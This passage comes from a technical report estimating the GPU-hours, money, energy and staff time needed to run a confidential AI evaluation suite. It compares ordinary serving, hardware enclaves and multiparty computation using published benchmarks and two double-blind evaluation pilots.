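where the heads are parallel parts of the attention step and the 2 stands for the key and the value. For Qwen3-8B this is 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes. If the software may use 85% of an 80 GB card, as in Verma's memory test, about 52 GB remains after loading the weights, enough for some 350,000 tokens of cache. That is room for well over 100 long answers but, on average, fewer than two agent attempts, whose transcripts grow from nothing to 400,000 tokens. (The last few turns would spill over to a second GPU.)

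At the average transcript length of 200,000 tokens, generating one output token requires reading 29.5 GB of cache and about 9 GB for its share of the weights. At 3,350 GB per second this takes 11.5 milliseconds, so 100 million such tokens take 320 GPU-hours. Real systems are slower than this limit. With one request, Verma's GPU reached 139.6 tokens per second, two-thirds of the possible 209. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the host processor takes to launch each small piece of work. If the agent tasks also reach two-thirds of the limit, their output takes about 480 GPU-hours. Their prompts add about 8 more, since attention over a long transcript takes extra arithmetic.

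The long answers and short questions add two or three hours, which brings the full-transcript baseline to roughly 500 GPU-hours. Almost all of that total is estimated from memory bandwidth rather than measured. Some measurements do support the assumption that generation slows as the transcript grows. When Yang and Armour let four models write up to 128,000 tokens, speed towards the end fell to between 19% and 46% of the speed at the start. That is a smaller slowdown than the formula predicts for Qwen3-8B. Newer designs often store a smaller cache, and 500 GPU-hours would be too high for such a model.

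Long transcripts also change the ranking of options from the token count:

| How the agent software treats the transcript | Prompt tokens processed | Estimated GPU-hours for the agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, cache kept between turns | 100 million | 490 |
| Full transcript, cache discarded between turns | 20 billion | 1,500 |
| Last three turns only | 600 million | 20 |

Discarding the cache increases the prompt tokens 200-fold but only triples the machine time, because decode over long transcripts already took a lot of machine time and prefill is efficient. Keeping only the last three turns requires processing six times as many prompt tokens as a full cache does, but takes about 4% of the GPU time. These ratios apply to ordinary GPUs and to anything that runs the model in much the same way, but a technique with a different balance between prefill and decode needs its own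 calculation.

### Money

The bill has three parts:

money = GPU-hours × hourly price + data transferred × network price + staff hours × hourly staff cost

Verma assumes $4 per hour for an H100 in August 2026, which is a planning figure, not a quoted market price. Chrapek and colleagues put the purchase price of a similar card at about $30,000 in 2025, so renting one for 7,500 hours, or just over ten months, would cost as much as buying it. An owner that keeps its cards busy for several years could therefore pay well under $4 per hour, even after adding the cost of the server. Chrapek and colleagues used "spot" prices, which are discounted because the cloud company can take the machines back at short notice. Spot machines suit short answers, which cost little to repeat, but they are risky for an agent attempt that runs for days unless the operator can save its state.

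At $4 per hour, the 500 GPU-hours of the full-transcript baseline cost $2,000. The 3.2 hours of the short-text baseline cost $13.

Network charges barely matter for an ordinary run. The suite's 246.5 million tokens are about 1 GB of text, and the weights are 16 GB. At an assumed $0.05 per gigabyte, sending both once costs less than a dollar. MPC sends far more data between its servers, and at the same price a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would cost $50,000. Cloud companies also commonly charge more for data that leaves their network than for data that stays inside one data centre, and MPC servers under separate control may well belong to different companies.

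Staff time can easily cost more than the machines. One engineer working on the run for a week at an assumed $100 per hour costs $4,000, twice the rental bill for the full-transcript baseline. More complicated techniques usually need more staff time, which speed measurements don't include.

### Energy

The energy formula has a similar form:

energy = GPU-hours × power per GPU × data-centre overhead

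An H100 in a standard server has a power limit of 700 watts. Yang and Armour cite Google's finding that serving a model uses about 1.7 times as much energy as the active chips alone. This factor covers the rest of the server, idle capacity and the building's own consumption, so it is broader than the usual measure of cooling and power losses. The full-transcript baseline therefore uses 500 GPU-hours × 0.7 kilowatts × 1.7 = 595 kilowatt-hours. At the $0.20 per kilowatt-hour that Yang and Armour use, the electricity costs about $120. A rental price normally includes electricity, so adding this to a renter's bill would count it twice.

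Using the 700-watt limit probably overstates the energy. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured power during decode on an H200, a newer card with the same 700-watt rating. The card drew 147 to 292 watts when serving a single request or a batch with up to about 1,000 tokens per answer. It approached its rating only for large batches with long outputs. With fewer than two attempts per GPU, each GPU might draw closer to 300 watts on the agent tasks, which would reduce the total to about 255 kilowatt-hours.

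A GPU can draw less power and still use more energy per token. When Yang and Armour reduced the load on eight H100s to a single request, power fell by a third but output fell to one eleventh of its previous level, so each token used 6.6 times as much energy. A secure technique that can't batch requests would suffer the same penalty on top of its own overhead. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that switching on enclave protection did not increase the GPU's energy use, so enclaves need no separate power figure.

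The conversions therefore use these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rental of one H100 | $4 per hour | Verma's assumption, August 2026 |
| Power of one H100 | 700 watts | power limit in Yang and Armour, October 2026 |
| Power of one large server processor | 500 watts | rating of the processors in Schambach and colleagues, 2026 |
| Data-centre overhead | 1.7 times | Google's 2025 figure, cited by Yang and Armour |
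| Electricity | $0.20 per kilowatt-hour | Yang and Armour, October 2026 |
| Network traffic | $0.05 per gigabyte | placeholder |
| Staff | $100 per hour | placeholder |

An evaluator should replace the rental price and both placeholders with real quotes. Each part of the bill is proportional to its price, so updating it takes one multiplication.

### What the bill includes and latency papers leave out

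Most papers measure a system that is already running and fully busy. This is sensible for comparing techniques, but an evaluator also pays for the time when the system is not fully busy. Verma says his costs per token exclude idle capacity, failures, networking, storage and the software that coordinates the machines. Yang and Armour cut the first 10% and the last 15% of each run from their energy measurements to remove the periods when the batch was filling up or emptying. In a suite with a few very long attempts, the emptying period can be long because a handful of GPUs keep working after most have finished.

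One-off setup usually takes little time. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds for the attestation of an enclave with a GPU, and even an hour would hardly matter over a week. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or the start-up of the protected machine. Setup takes significant time only if the operator repeats it for every item, for example by starting a fresh enclave for each of the suite's 15,500 attempts. At 1.2 seconds each, attestation alone would then take about five hours.

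Offline preparation can be much larger than the online work. Many MPC protocols use up random numbers that the servers must prepare in advance, in a form that depends on the computation but not on the question. A paper may report only the "online" time, which starts when the question arrives. That is the time that matters to a chat user, because the servers can prepare overnight. An evaluator has to pay for both phases, including fresh preparation for every token. FHE also needs preparation. The developer may need to convert the weights into a special format, and the evaluator has to generate and send large keys. Most of this work is done once, so its cost can be spread over the whole suite, as long as the keys stay the same.

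The cost estimate should start from the hours booked, because reserved machines cost money even when idle. If an evaluator books eight H100s for a week because it doesn't know exactly when the developer will deliver the model, it pays for 8 × 168 = 1,344 GPU-hours. At $4 per GPU-hour that is $5,376, even if the suite uses only 500 of those hours. For energy, the 1.7 factor already includes some idle capacity, so applying it to all the booked hours would count part of the idle time twice.

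Agent tasks also spend time waiting for tools. If a tool takes 30 seconds on average, 200 turns add 1.7 hours to each attempt, or 833 hours across the 500 attempts. An ordinary chat service fills such gaps with other requests, but here the waiting attempt's cache takes up so much of the GPU's memory that there is little room for another. Leaving the caches in place could nearly double the GPU-hours for the agent tasks, from 490 to about 960. Moving each cache to the server's main memory during the waits would free the GPU, but that memory would need to be protected too.

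## What the suite costs inside a hardware enclave

Inside an enclave the model works on ordinary numbers, so the estimate can start from the compute used by an unprotected run, about 500 GPU-hours for the reference suite with full agent transcripts. Protection slows the run by some percentage and adds jobs such as agreeing on the software and checking the machine. Those jobs take minutes of machine time but possibly weeks of staff time, and neither of the two pilots described below reports its staff hours.

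### Agreeing on the code

Attestation doesn't show whether the software in an enclave would copy the questions to the developer, so people from both sides have to read the code before they approve it.

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined timed this process with staff from Anthropic and the UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets. GPT-2, a small, old language model, replaced Anthropic's weights, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced AISI's questions. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of both and submitted it with rules on its inputs, its outputs and how it could run. Each organisation then reviewed and signed it.

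With everyone on the same call, creating, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the model and data into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that, and people spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run.

A real suite would almost certainly take longer. The 28 minutes exclude the setup, in which each side had to prepare its own cluster of servers and open its firewall to the others. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also wanted to measure how long each organisation took to get internal approval, but they give no figure. The lawyers had little to object to because neither the model nor the data was secret.

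*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that Google DeepMind had run a second pilot with real secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the research institute AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts. The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives no run time, number of prompts or cost. It puts the overhead at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, not the pilot. Trask and colleagues considered legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

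The review was also less complete than the design requires. Each side may hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. But Gemini's code relies on Google's own unpublished functions, and Trask and colleagues judged that replacing them would take too much engineering for this project. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. If an evaluator insisted on full inspection, the developer would have to replace those functions first, which could easily cost more than the run.

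Agent tasks would need more review than either pilot did. Both pilots used fixed inputs, so the results could leave the enclave once, at the end. An agent issues a command every turn and waits for a tool to respond. If the tools run inside the enclave, both sides must approve the whole test environment. If they run on the evaluator's machines, the approved software needs an open connection to those machines throughout the run, and the developer will want to be sure no weights can leave through it.

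### Checking the machine and loading the model

The next step is attestation, which Schambach and colleagues measured at 1.2 seconds. That is a best case, because the verifier ran on the same machine and already had the manufacturer's certificates. They also had to skip one check that their pre-production processor could not pass. Attestation over the internet might take a few seconds.

They added a check on the application itself, which took another 0.015 seconds. Without it, an administrator of a cluster run with Kubernetes, a common program for managing servers, could open a session inside the protected machine and read its data.

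The developer then sends the weights over an encrypted connection. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model come to 16 GB and take about two minutes to send at one gigabit per second. Moving them from the processor's memory to the GPU's takes a few seconds more. With protection on, Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on this link in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 with it off. The encryption uses only one processor core per GPU, so adding cores doesn't speed up the transfer.

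Slow loading matters only if it happens often. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), one H100 switched between three models during 20-minute runs. Throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, mainly because each switch under protection meant encrypting a whole model again. An evaluator with three versions to test can avoid repeated switching by finishing all the attempts on one version before loading the next.

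### Where the slowdown comes from

Protection hardly slows the GPU's own arithmetic. The delays come from encrypting the commands and data that move between chips. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai traced these delays on NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU one generation newer than the H100. They ran each model twice on the same host, disks and GPUs, changing only whether protection was on. They rebooted before each measurement because leftover state from earlier jobs had once made a 2% slowdown look like 16%.

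The first delay comes from the commands the processor sends the GPU to generate each token. Each command took 3.45 microseconds to send without protection and 15.7 with it. A typical serving program sends about 185 commands per decode step, so protection adds about 2.3 milliseconds to each step. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model and eight requests at a time, a step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it, which matches that estimate.

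A CUDA graph can reduce this delay by recording the commands for a step so that the GPU can replay them after a single instruction. In a simplified model of decode, recording the whole step cut the protected run from 2.41 to 1.04 times the unprotected time. Real serving programs often record the step in pieces, so they still have some of the delay.

The second delay comes from reading back the result. After each step, the processor copies the chosen token from the GPU, and normally the GPU starts the next step during the copy. With protection on, the copy passes through an encrypted buffer and the GPU has to wait for it. This raised the time per step from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds for Qwen3-8B, with 64 requests at a time on an unmodified version of SGLang, a popular serving program. Asad and Grunseid fixed this by moving the copy to a separate worker thread, but the standard versions of the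 serving programs did not yet include the change.

A model that is too large for one GPU has a third source of delay. The GPUs exchange intermediate results in every layer, and on the B200 the hardware encrypts this traffic too. Encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by roughly 10–18% and raised the delay for a short message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU and avoids this delay.

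### Why the published overheads range from almost nothing to 64%

Some papers report the throughput lost and others the extra time needed, and the two diverge as the slowdown grows:

extra GPU time = lost throughput ÷ (1 − lost throughput)

A 39% loss of throughput means 64% more GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues report that throughput "drops by" 17.7% for Mistral-7B, but they divide the difference by the protected speed, so the figure is the increase in running time. The percentages in Schambach and colleagues also match their latency measurements only if read as increases in running time.

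Three more measurements come from Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on both cards, and Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on an H100. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a test by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. That test ran on the enclave service of Tinfoil, McCann-Sayles and Verma's own company. The table shows every measurement as extra GPU time.

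| Measurement | GPU | Model | Extra GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3.1 8B | 3–7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8–10% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B | 5–8% |
| Wang and colleagues, fixed request rate | H100 | Mistral-7B | 18% |
| Schambach and colleagues, batches of 64 down to 1 | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 35–63% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma, ordinary serving | eight H200s | GLM-5.1 | 7% |
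| Asad and Grunseid, unmodified software | B200 | Qwen3-8B | 52–64% |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | about 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 1.5–3% |

The speed of the unprotected run explains part of this range. Most of the delay is a roughly fixed amount of time per step, so it adds a larger percentage to a shorter step. Schambach and colleagues stored the weights in 8 bits and used NVIDIA's optimised software on a fast card, so their steps were very short. At the other extreme, Zhu and colleagues found no overhead for a compressed 70-billion-parameter model on an H100, but that model produced only 2.5 tokens per second. Each step took 400 milliseconds, so a delay of a few milliseconds was negligible.

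Software is the other main factor. Asad and Grunseid conclude that a well-configured system loses about 1–3% of its throughput, and that losses of 30–40% come from avoidable settings. Their evidence for the first claim is weaker for small models than for large ones. The 34–39% loss is for Qwen3-8B, while the loss of under 1% is for a 72-billion-parameter model, whose longer steps would hide more of any remaining delay. Even the larger model lost 6.5% in the worst of ten combinations of prompt and answer length. But they also report that the fix cut the time per step on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, in line with the unprotected run, so a small model may well lose almost as little as a large one.

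For a small model on a rented H100, the 18% slowdown reported by Wang and colleagues is probably the best guide. They used the same Google machine type as the DeepMind pilot, with the same Intel protection, and loaded it heavily, as an evaluation suite would. They did not investigate the cause of the slowdown, so it isn't clear how much better software would reduce it.

Asad and Grunseid's finding that protection doesn't increase energy use holds only for power draw. In the Qwen3-8B test, the GPU drew 543 watts instead of 687 because it spent more time waiting. Throughput fell by a larger proportion, so each token used about 29% more energy. In a test of another model, protection reduced throughput by about 2%, and energy per token barely changed. An energy estimate for an enclave therefore has to include the extra GPU-hours.

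### Why an evaluation suite suits an enclave

A fixed delay per decode step adds less time per token when many requests share the step. A delay of 2.3 milliseconds, for example, would add 89 GPU-hours if the GPU processed one request at a time, because the reference suite's 140 million output tokens would need 140 million steps. In batches of 128, which a bulk job can keep full, it would add only 0.7 GPU-hours.

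Batching helps the agent tasks less, because an H100 has room for fewer than two of their long transcripts on average. But the long transcripts also make each step slower, so a given delay is a smaller share of the step. The baseline allows about 17 milliseconds of GPU time per agent output token, or about 30 milliseconds per step with 1.75 attempts sharing the GPU. Adding the 2.8 milliseconds that Qwen3-8B lost with unmodified software would lengthen that step by about 9%. This figure is rough because it combines H100 estimates with a B200 delay, but it suggests that the 64% overhead from short texts wouldn't carry over to long agent runs. Asad and Grunseid also found no measurable slowdown for MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs with prompts of about 32,000 tokens and answers of 2,048.

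Short outputs after long prompts are the least favourable case, at least for a model spread over several GPUs. During prefill the GPUs exchange results for every prompt token at once, and they have to wait for that traffic. During decode they exchange much less, and most of the delay is hidden behind memory reads. With 1,024 prompt tokens on eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput when answers were 256 tokens long, 7.0% at 1,024 tokens and 1.1% at 2,048. (The paper's summary groups short answers with the 30–40% losses, but 14.4% is what this test measured.)

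The reference suite's 5,000 short questions, with one output token each, are an extreme version of this case. But together they take less than a minute of GPU time on the unprotected 8-billion-parameter model, so even doubling that time would be negligible. The slowdown would be noticeable only in a suite made up almost entirely of such questions and run on a model that needs several GPUs.

Tests that look inside the model are also poorly suited to an enclave. Pour Demain's test used a tool that copies out the model's intermediate values as each layer runs, which doesn't work with CUDA graphs. With the tool in use, protection added 33% overhead on GLM-5.1 instead of 7%. In another set of timings from McCann-Sayles and Verma, the tool itself added more time than protection did. An ordinary unprotected run took 0.445 seconds, the same run with the tool took 1.567, and protection raised that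 to 2.168. The reference suite contains no tests of this kind.

### GPU-hours and the longest chain

The estimates below apply three overheads to the unprotected baseline for an 8-billion-parameter model on H100s.

| Overhead | Short-text baseline | Full-transcript baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 GPU-hours | 500 GPU-hours |
| 3%, well-configured software | 3.3 | 515 |
| 18%, as on a rented H100 | 3.8 | 590 |
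| 64%, unmodified software in the worst case | 5.2 | 820 |

A reasonable planning figure is 590 GPU-hours. The agent tasks account for nearly all of that total, and the figure is probably a little high for them because their steps are so long.

Better software could reduce it to about 515 GPU-hours, but someone has to review the modified code before both sides approve it. At the prices assumed earlier, the 75 GPU-hours saved are worth about three hours of an engineer's time, so for a small model the review could easily cost more than the new software saves.

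The longest sequence of steps that must run in order is one agent attempt. At 30 milliseconds per token, its 200,000 output tokens take about 1.7 hours without protection and 2.0 hours with the enclave's 18% overhead. Tools that take 30 seconds per turn add another 1.7 hours, for a total of 3.7 hours, so the agent tasks still fit well within a one-week deadline. Eight GPUs would finish the 590 GPU-hours in about three days, and each GPU can have its own enclave because the model fits on one card.

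Waiting for tools adds more GPU time than the enclave's protection does. Leaving the KV caches on the GPU during the waits adds about 470 GPU-hours, as in an ordinary run, which brings the total to 1,060 GPU-hours, or five and a half days on eight GPUs. The evaluator can instead move each cache to CPU memory, which the enclave also protects. An average cache is 29.5 GB, so at 10 GB per second it takes about 3 seconds to move out and 3 to move back, or 164 hours over 100,000 turns. At 3.5 GB per second, the transfers would take 468 hours, and moving the cache would save almost nothing. Asad and Grunseid advise against moving it. That makes sense for a chat service, but an evaluator whose tools are slow should measure the transfer speed before deciding.

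The remaining costs do not depend on the number of tokens:

| Step | Machine time | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the code | almost none | half an hour in the smallest pilot, unreported for real secrets |
| Attest eight enclaves | about 10 seconds in total | checking the expected fingerprints |
| Send and load the weights | a few minutes | almost none |
| Release the results and wipe | seconds | almost none, unless something failed |

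Wiping is quick because the processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Anything the enclave wrote to disk also becomes unreadable, because the keys to that data existed only in the enclave's memory. In the 2024 pilot, the enclave shut down as soon as it had sent the results.

Failures are harder to diagnose and fix than in an ordinary run. An enclave for this purpose has remote login disabled, so an engineer can't repair a broken task. NVIDIA's protected mode also switches off the usual tools for timing work on the GPU, because they could leak information. Error messages can leave only if the approved software sends them, and changing that software changes its fingerprint and requires another approval. An evaluator should therefore rehearse the full setup with a public model and practice tasks, and agree in advance on which error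 messages may leave the enclave.

### Physical custody and security updates

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list some of the attacks that researchers have found on several generations of enclave hardware. The speed measurements don't include the cost of defending against such attacks. Schambach and colleagues exclude attacks that infer secrets from a chip's observable behaviour, and Asad and Grunseid don't test whether the protection holds. The two sides may want additional safeguards if the suite's questions are dangerous and the model's weights are valuable.

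One safeguard is control over who can touch the machine. Chrapek and colleagues point out that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between cards, although Blackwell GPUs do. If each side posts one person to watch the server throughout a three-day run on eight GPUs, that takes about 150 hours of staff time. On 64 GPUs, the run would take a little over nine hours and require less than 20 hours of staff time. The number of GPU-hours is the same either way, so an evaluator that pays for guards should use more machines for less time. Locks, seals and cameras would reduce the staff time further. But an ordinary cloud customer can't post guards in the provider's building, so this safeguard probably requires a dedicated server in a room that both sides can inspect.

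An enclave that uses only the processor is another option for small models, since server processors do encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues found that protection reduced the throughput of these enclaves by less than 10%. For single requests with short texts, a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a processor. The processor's cost advantage disappeared at batches of 128 or with longer prompts, so it would be of little use for the reference suite.

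Security updates take little machine time. The attestation includes the version of the chip's low-level software, and Trask and colleagues note that a verifier can reject anything older than a version it chooses. When the manufacturer releases a fix, the operator installs it, both sides update the version they accept, and the enclave restarts. An update in the middle of a run on eight GPUs would lose about eight GPU-hours of work on unfinished attempts, and attesting again would take seconds.

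The staff time depends on what the update changes. A fix to the chip's own software leaves the approved code unchanged, but a fix to the operating system changes the fingerprint. Ideally, an independent party would then rebuild the system from its source code to confirm the new fingerprint. This was impossible in the DeepMind pilot because building the system required Google's private signing keys, so the two sides had to rely on the values Google published.

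If an attacker extracts the secrets inside a chip, an update can't undo the leak. The chip's attestations become worthless, so the operator has to stop using it. The evaluator also has to replace any questions that leaked.

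## What the suite costs under multiparty computation

Multiparty computation (MPC) avoids relying on a chip whose secrets might leak, but its servers must exchange messages throughout the calculation. For models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, published systems take from about 3 to over 200 seconds per output token. At 3 seconds, one agent attempt from the reference suite takes a week, and at 200 seconds it takes more than a year. Most of these timings leave out preparation, which can move far more data than the run itself.

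### Multiplying two numbers that neither server knows

In the earlier example, a weight of 7 became 62 on one server and 45 on the other, with numbers wrapping around at 100. Suppose the evaluator's question contributes a 3, which the servers hold as 81 and 22. To add the two numbers, each server adds its own shares without sending anything to the other. The first server gets 43 and the second gets 67. Together these make 110, which wraps around to 10.

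Multiplication requires random numbers prepared in advance. *Comet* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which uses a "Beaver triple" of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. A third party, often called the dealer, can create the triple and give each server a share of it.

| | Value | Server 1 | Server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| Number from the question | 3 | 81 | 22 |
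| *a* | 12 | 30 | 82 |
| *b* | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| *c* = *a* × *b* | 8 (from 108) | 71 | 37 |

Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of the weight and sends the result to the other. The results are 32 and 63, so both servers learn *d* = 95, which is 7 − 12 after wrapping around. They do the same with *b* and the question's number and learn *e* = 94. Neither *d* nor *e* reveals anything, because *a* and *b* are random. The product is then

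weight × number = *c* + *d* × *b* + *e* × *a* + *d* × *e*

Each server works out its part from its own shares, and only server 1 adds the last term. The parts are 71 and 50, which add up to 121 and wrap around to 21.

So one multiplication takes one exchange of messages and uses up one triple. The triple can't be reused because if the servers hid two different secrets with the same *a*, anyone who saw both messages could subtract one from the other to get the difference between the secrets.

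### Why a transformer needs so many rounds

A round is an exchange of messages that the next step has to wait for. The servers can do all the multiplications needed to multiply two matrices in one round, so matrix products add few rounds. Most of the rounds come from comparisons, exponentials and divisions, which the servers have to compute in many smaller steps, one after another.

In *PermLLM*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the communication needed by two older systems. PUMA needed roughly 200 rounds for a common activation function and about 1,500 for one transformer layer of the width used in 7-billion-parameter models. MPCFormer needed only 53 rounds for such a layer but sent about 3 GB of data, because it hid the whole weight matrix again for every multiplication, although the weights never change. A system can avoid nearly all of that traffic by hiding the weights once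 and reusing the result. PermLLM does this and sends about 0.5 MB per layer.

(The paper gives these amounts in "Mb", but they must be megabytes. MPCFormer's layer took 260 seconds at 100 megabits per second, and 3,074 megabits would have taken only 31.)

### The time for one token

The time per token has three parts:

time per token ≈ computation + bytes ÷ bandwidth + rounds × network delay

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses this formula to project its measurements onto slower networks. Its example is BERT-base, a small language model with 12 layers, processing 128 tokens on two servers. Each server sends 0.891 GB, so 1.78 GB crosses the network. The second-to-last column below shows the total minus computation and data.

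| Network | Computation | Data | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB per second, 0.5 ms delay | 1.02 s | 1.78 s | 0.56 s | 3.36 s |
| 400 MB per second, 4 ms delay | 1.02 s | 4.46 s | 4.46 s | 9.94 s |

Both rows imply about 1,100 rounds, or 93 per layer, as do the per-layer figures for the 24-layer BERT-large. If an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers needs the same number per layer, each pass takes about 3,000 rounds. This adds 1.5 seconds at a delay of 0.5 milliseconds and 30 seconds at 10 milliseconds. With one server in California and the other in London, where a message and its reply take perhaps 140 milliseconds, the rounds would add seven minutes per token. The two sides therefore need to put their servers in the same city, even if different companies run them.

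Batching reduces the cost of the rounds because the servers can put the messages for many requests into the same exchange. It reduces part of the computation too, since the requests share the weights. It doesn't reduce the data, because every request has its own secrets to hide. In a batch of *B* requests, the machine time per token is roughly

computation for the batch ÷ *B* + bytes per token ÷ bandwidth + rounds × network delay ÷ *B*

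Batching makes the longest chain take longer, however, because each step has to send *B* times as much data before any request gets its next token. On an ordinary GPU, a batch of 128 made each request only about 50% slower, but under MPC a large batch on a slow link can make each request many times slower.

### What researchers have measured

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) claims the first run of a model as large as LLaMA-7B under MPC. The run used three servers, each with 128 processor threads and a terabyte of memory. The paper's table gives about 200 seconds for one token after an 8-token prompt, rather than the "five minutes" in its title. Two output tokens took 365 seconds. Little of that was network time, since even 1,500 rounds per layer would add only five seconds at the servers' 0.1-millisecond network delay.

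PUMA's data volumes suggest that it had no KV cache. The servers sent 0.907 GB for a 4-token prompt and 1.794 GB for an 8-token prompt, or about 0.22 GB per token processed. The second output token added 2.06 GB, about what processing all nine tokens again would take. The time per token would therefore grow with the length of the answer, so 200 seconds is too low for all but very short texts. With a cache, the figure for short texts should be lower.

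PermLLM, a year later, generated text with ChatGLM-6B at about 3 seconds per token. It ran on GPUs over a simulated 1-gigabit-per-second network with a delay of 10 milliseconds, which is typical of two cities 400 km apart. At 100 megabits per second and 20 milliseconds, it took about 7 seconds per token. A single layer took 0.04 seconds with no network delay and 0.12 seconds with the 10-millisecond one, so about two-thirds of the latter time was spent waiting for messages. PermLLM gets this speed by giving up part of the protection, as described below.

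Progress since then hasn't been steady. Yan and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a conventional system that needed over 60 minutes to produce 16 tokens after a 512-token prompt at 5 gigabits per second. That is at least 225 seconds per output token, including the time spent on the prompt, and more than 90% of the total time went to communication. Their own system, Comet, is 1.87 to 2.63 times faster than the systems they compared it with. It predicts which parts of the network will output zero and skips them, which works best with the ReLU activation function. Newer models mostly use other functions, so the developer would have to swap in ReLU and retrain the model a little, and the evaluator would then be testing a version that won't be released.

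FuseFSS, from 2026, took 6.2 seconds for one pass of LLaMA-3.1-8B over 16 tokens and 10.6 seconds over 64, using two servers with one GPU each. These timings leave out the projected network delays and don't cover generating an answer. FuseFSS uses function secret sharing, in which a dealer gives each server a key for every comparison. The servers can then evaluate the comparison with very few messages, but the keys are very large.

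The newest of these systems built for generation is much slower. In *Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse*, Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues (2026) combine MPC with homomorphic encryption and keep the KV cache encrypted between tokens. They tested GPT-2 (about 0.12 billion parameters) on one workstation processor. One of its 12 blocks took 9.6 seconds at 64 tokens and 65.6 seconds at 512, and attention over the cache accounted for 57 of the 65.6 seconds. This implies 13 minutes per token for the whole model at that length. The paper reports a 4.4- to 7.6-fold speedup over BOLT, an earlier system without an encrypted cache, but its breakdown by block shows only a 1.2- to 3.4-fold speedup.

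| System | Model | Who computes | Network | Prompt or text length | Time | Data reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, Dong and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | three servers | 20 GB per second as printed, 0.1 ms | 8 tokens | 200 s for one token | 1.8 GB |
| PermLLM, Zheng and colleagues | ChatGLM-6B | two parties and a helper | 1 Gbps, 10 ms | 6–62 tokens | about 3 s per token | about 20 MB per token |
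| Baseline in Yan and colleagues | OPT-6.7B and Llama2-7B | two or more servers and a dealer | 5 Gbps | 512 tokens | over 60 min for 16 tokens | – |
| FuseFSS, Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | two servers and a dealer | no added delay | 64 tokens | 10.6 s per pass | 160 GB of keys |
| CryptoGen, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 | two parties | one workstation | 512 tokens | 65.6 s per block | – |

All five assume semi-honest parties. PermLLM also exposes some intermediate values, and Comet reveals how many outputs are zero. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise, so an evaluator would have to check that a FuseFSS run hides them.

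MPC works with rounded numbers and often replaces exponentials and activation functions with simpler approximations. This does little harm on short tests. FuseFSS stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary model's accuracy, and PUMA produced the same tokens as ordinary LLaMA-7B. But none of the papers discussed here tests an answer of thousands of tokens, and a small error early in an agent run could change one token and, with it, the rest of the run. An evaluator should therefore compare protected and unprotected scores on practice tasks first.

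### What PermLLM's shuffled values reveal

PermLLM computes the slowest steps on shuffled plaintext instead of on shares. The two parties shuffle the values with a secret permutation, and the user, who would be the evaluator here, sees the shuffled list in the clear. The user applies the function at ordinary speed, and the parties undo the shuffle on shares of the result. This takes three rounds of communication for any function.

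Zheng and colleagues argue that the user can't recover the order, because a list of 4,096 values has more than 2^43250 possible orders and the attention scores have at least 2^117. But shuffling hides only the order. The evaluator still sees every true value, so it can compute the largest value, the average and the spread for every token in every layer.

The developer bears this risk, since the evaluator already knows its own questions. Over the reference suite, the evaluator would collect such lists for 140 million output tokens, on prompts it chose. PermLLM leaves open whether someone could use them to reconstruct part of the weights. It describes its security assumption as non-standard and tests no such attack. PermLLM also makes a small set of weights public, less than 0.01% of the total. It hides the rest behind random noise about 100 times their size, whereas standard secret sharing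 would hide them completely.

The questions are safer because the developer never sees the lists of shuffled values. Somebody who had both the lists and the model could guess a question, run it through the model and check whether the resulting values match. The evaluator therefore shouldn't hand its role to an outside server that might cooperate with the developer.

A developer worried about theft could reasonably refuse PermLLM. The 3-second figure is still useful as an optimistic case.

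### Preparation, which latency figures leave out

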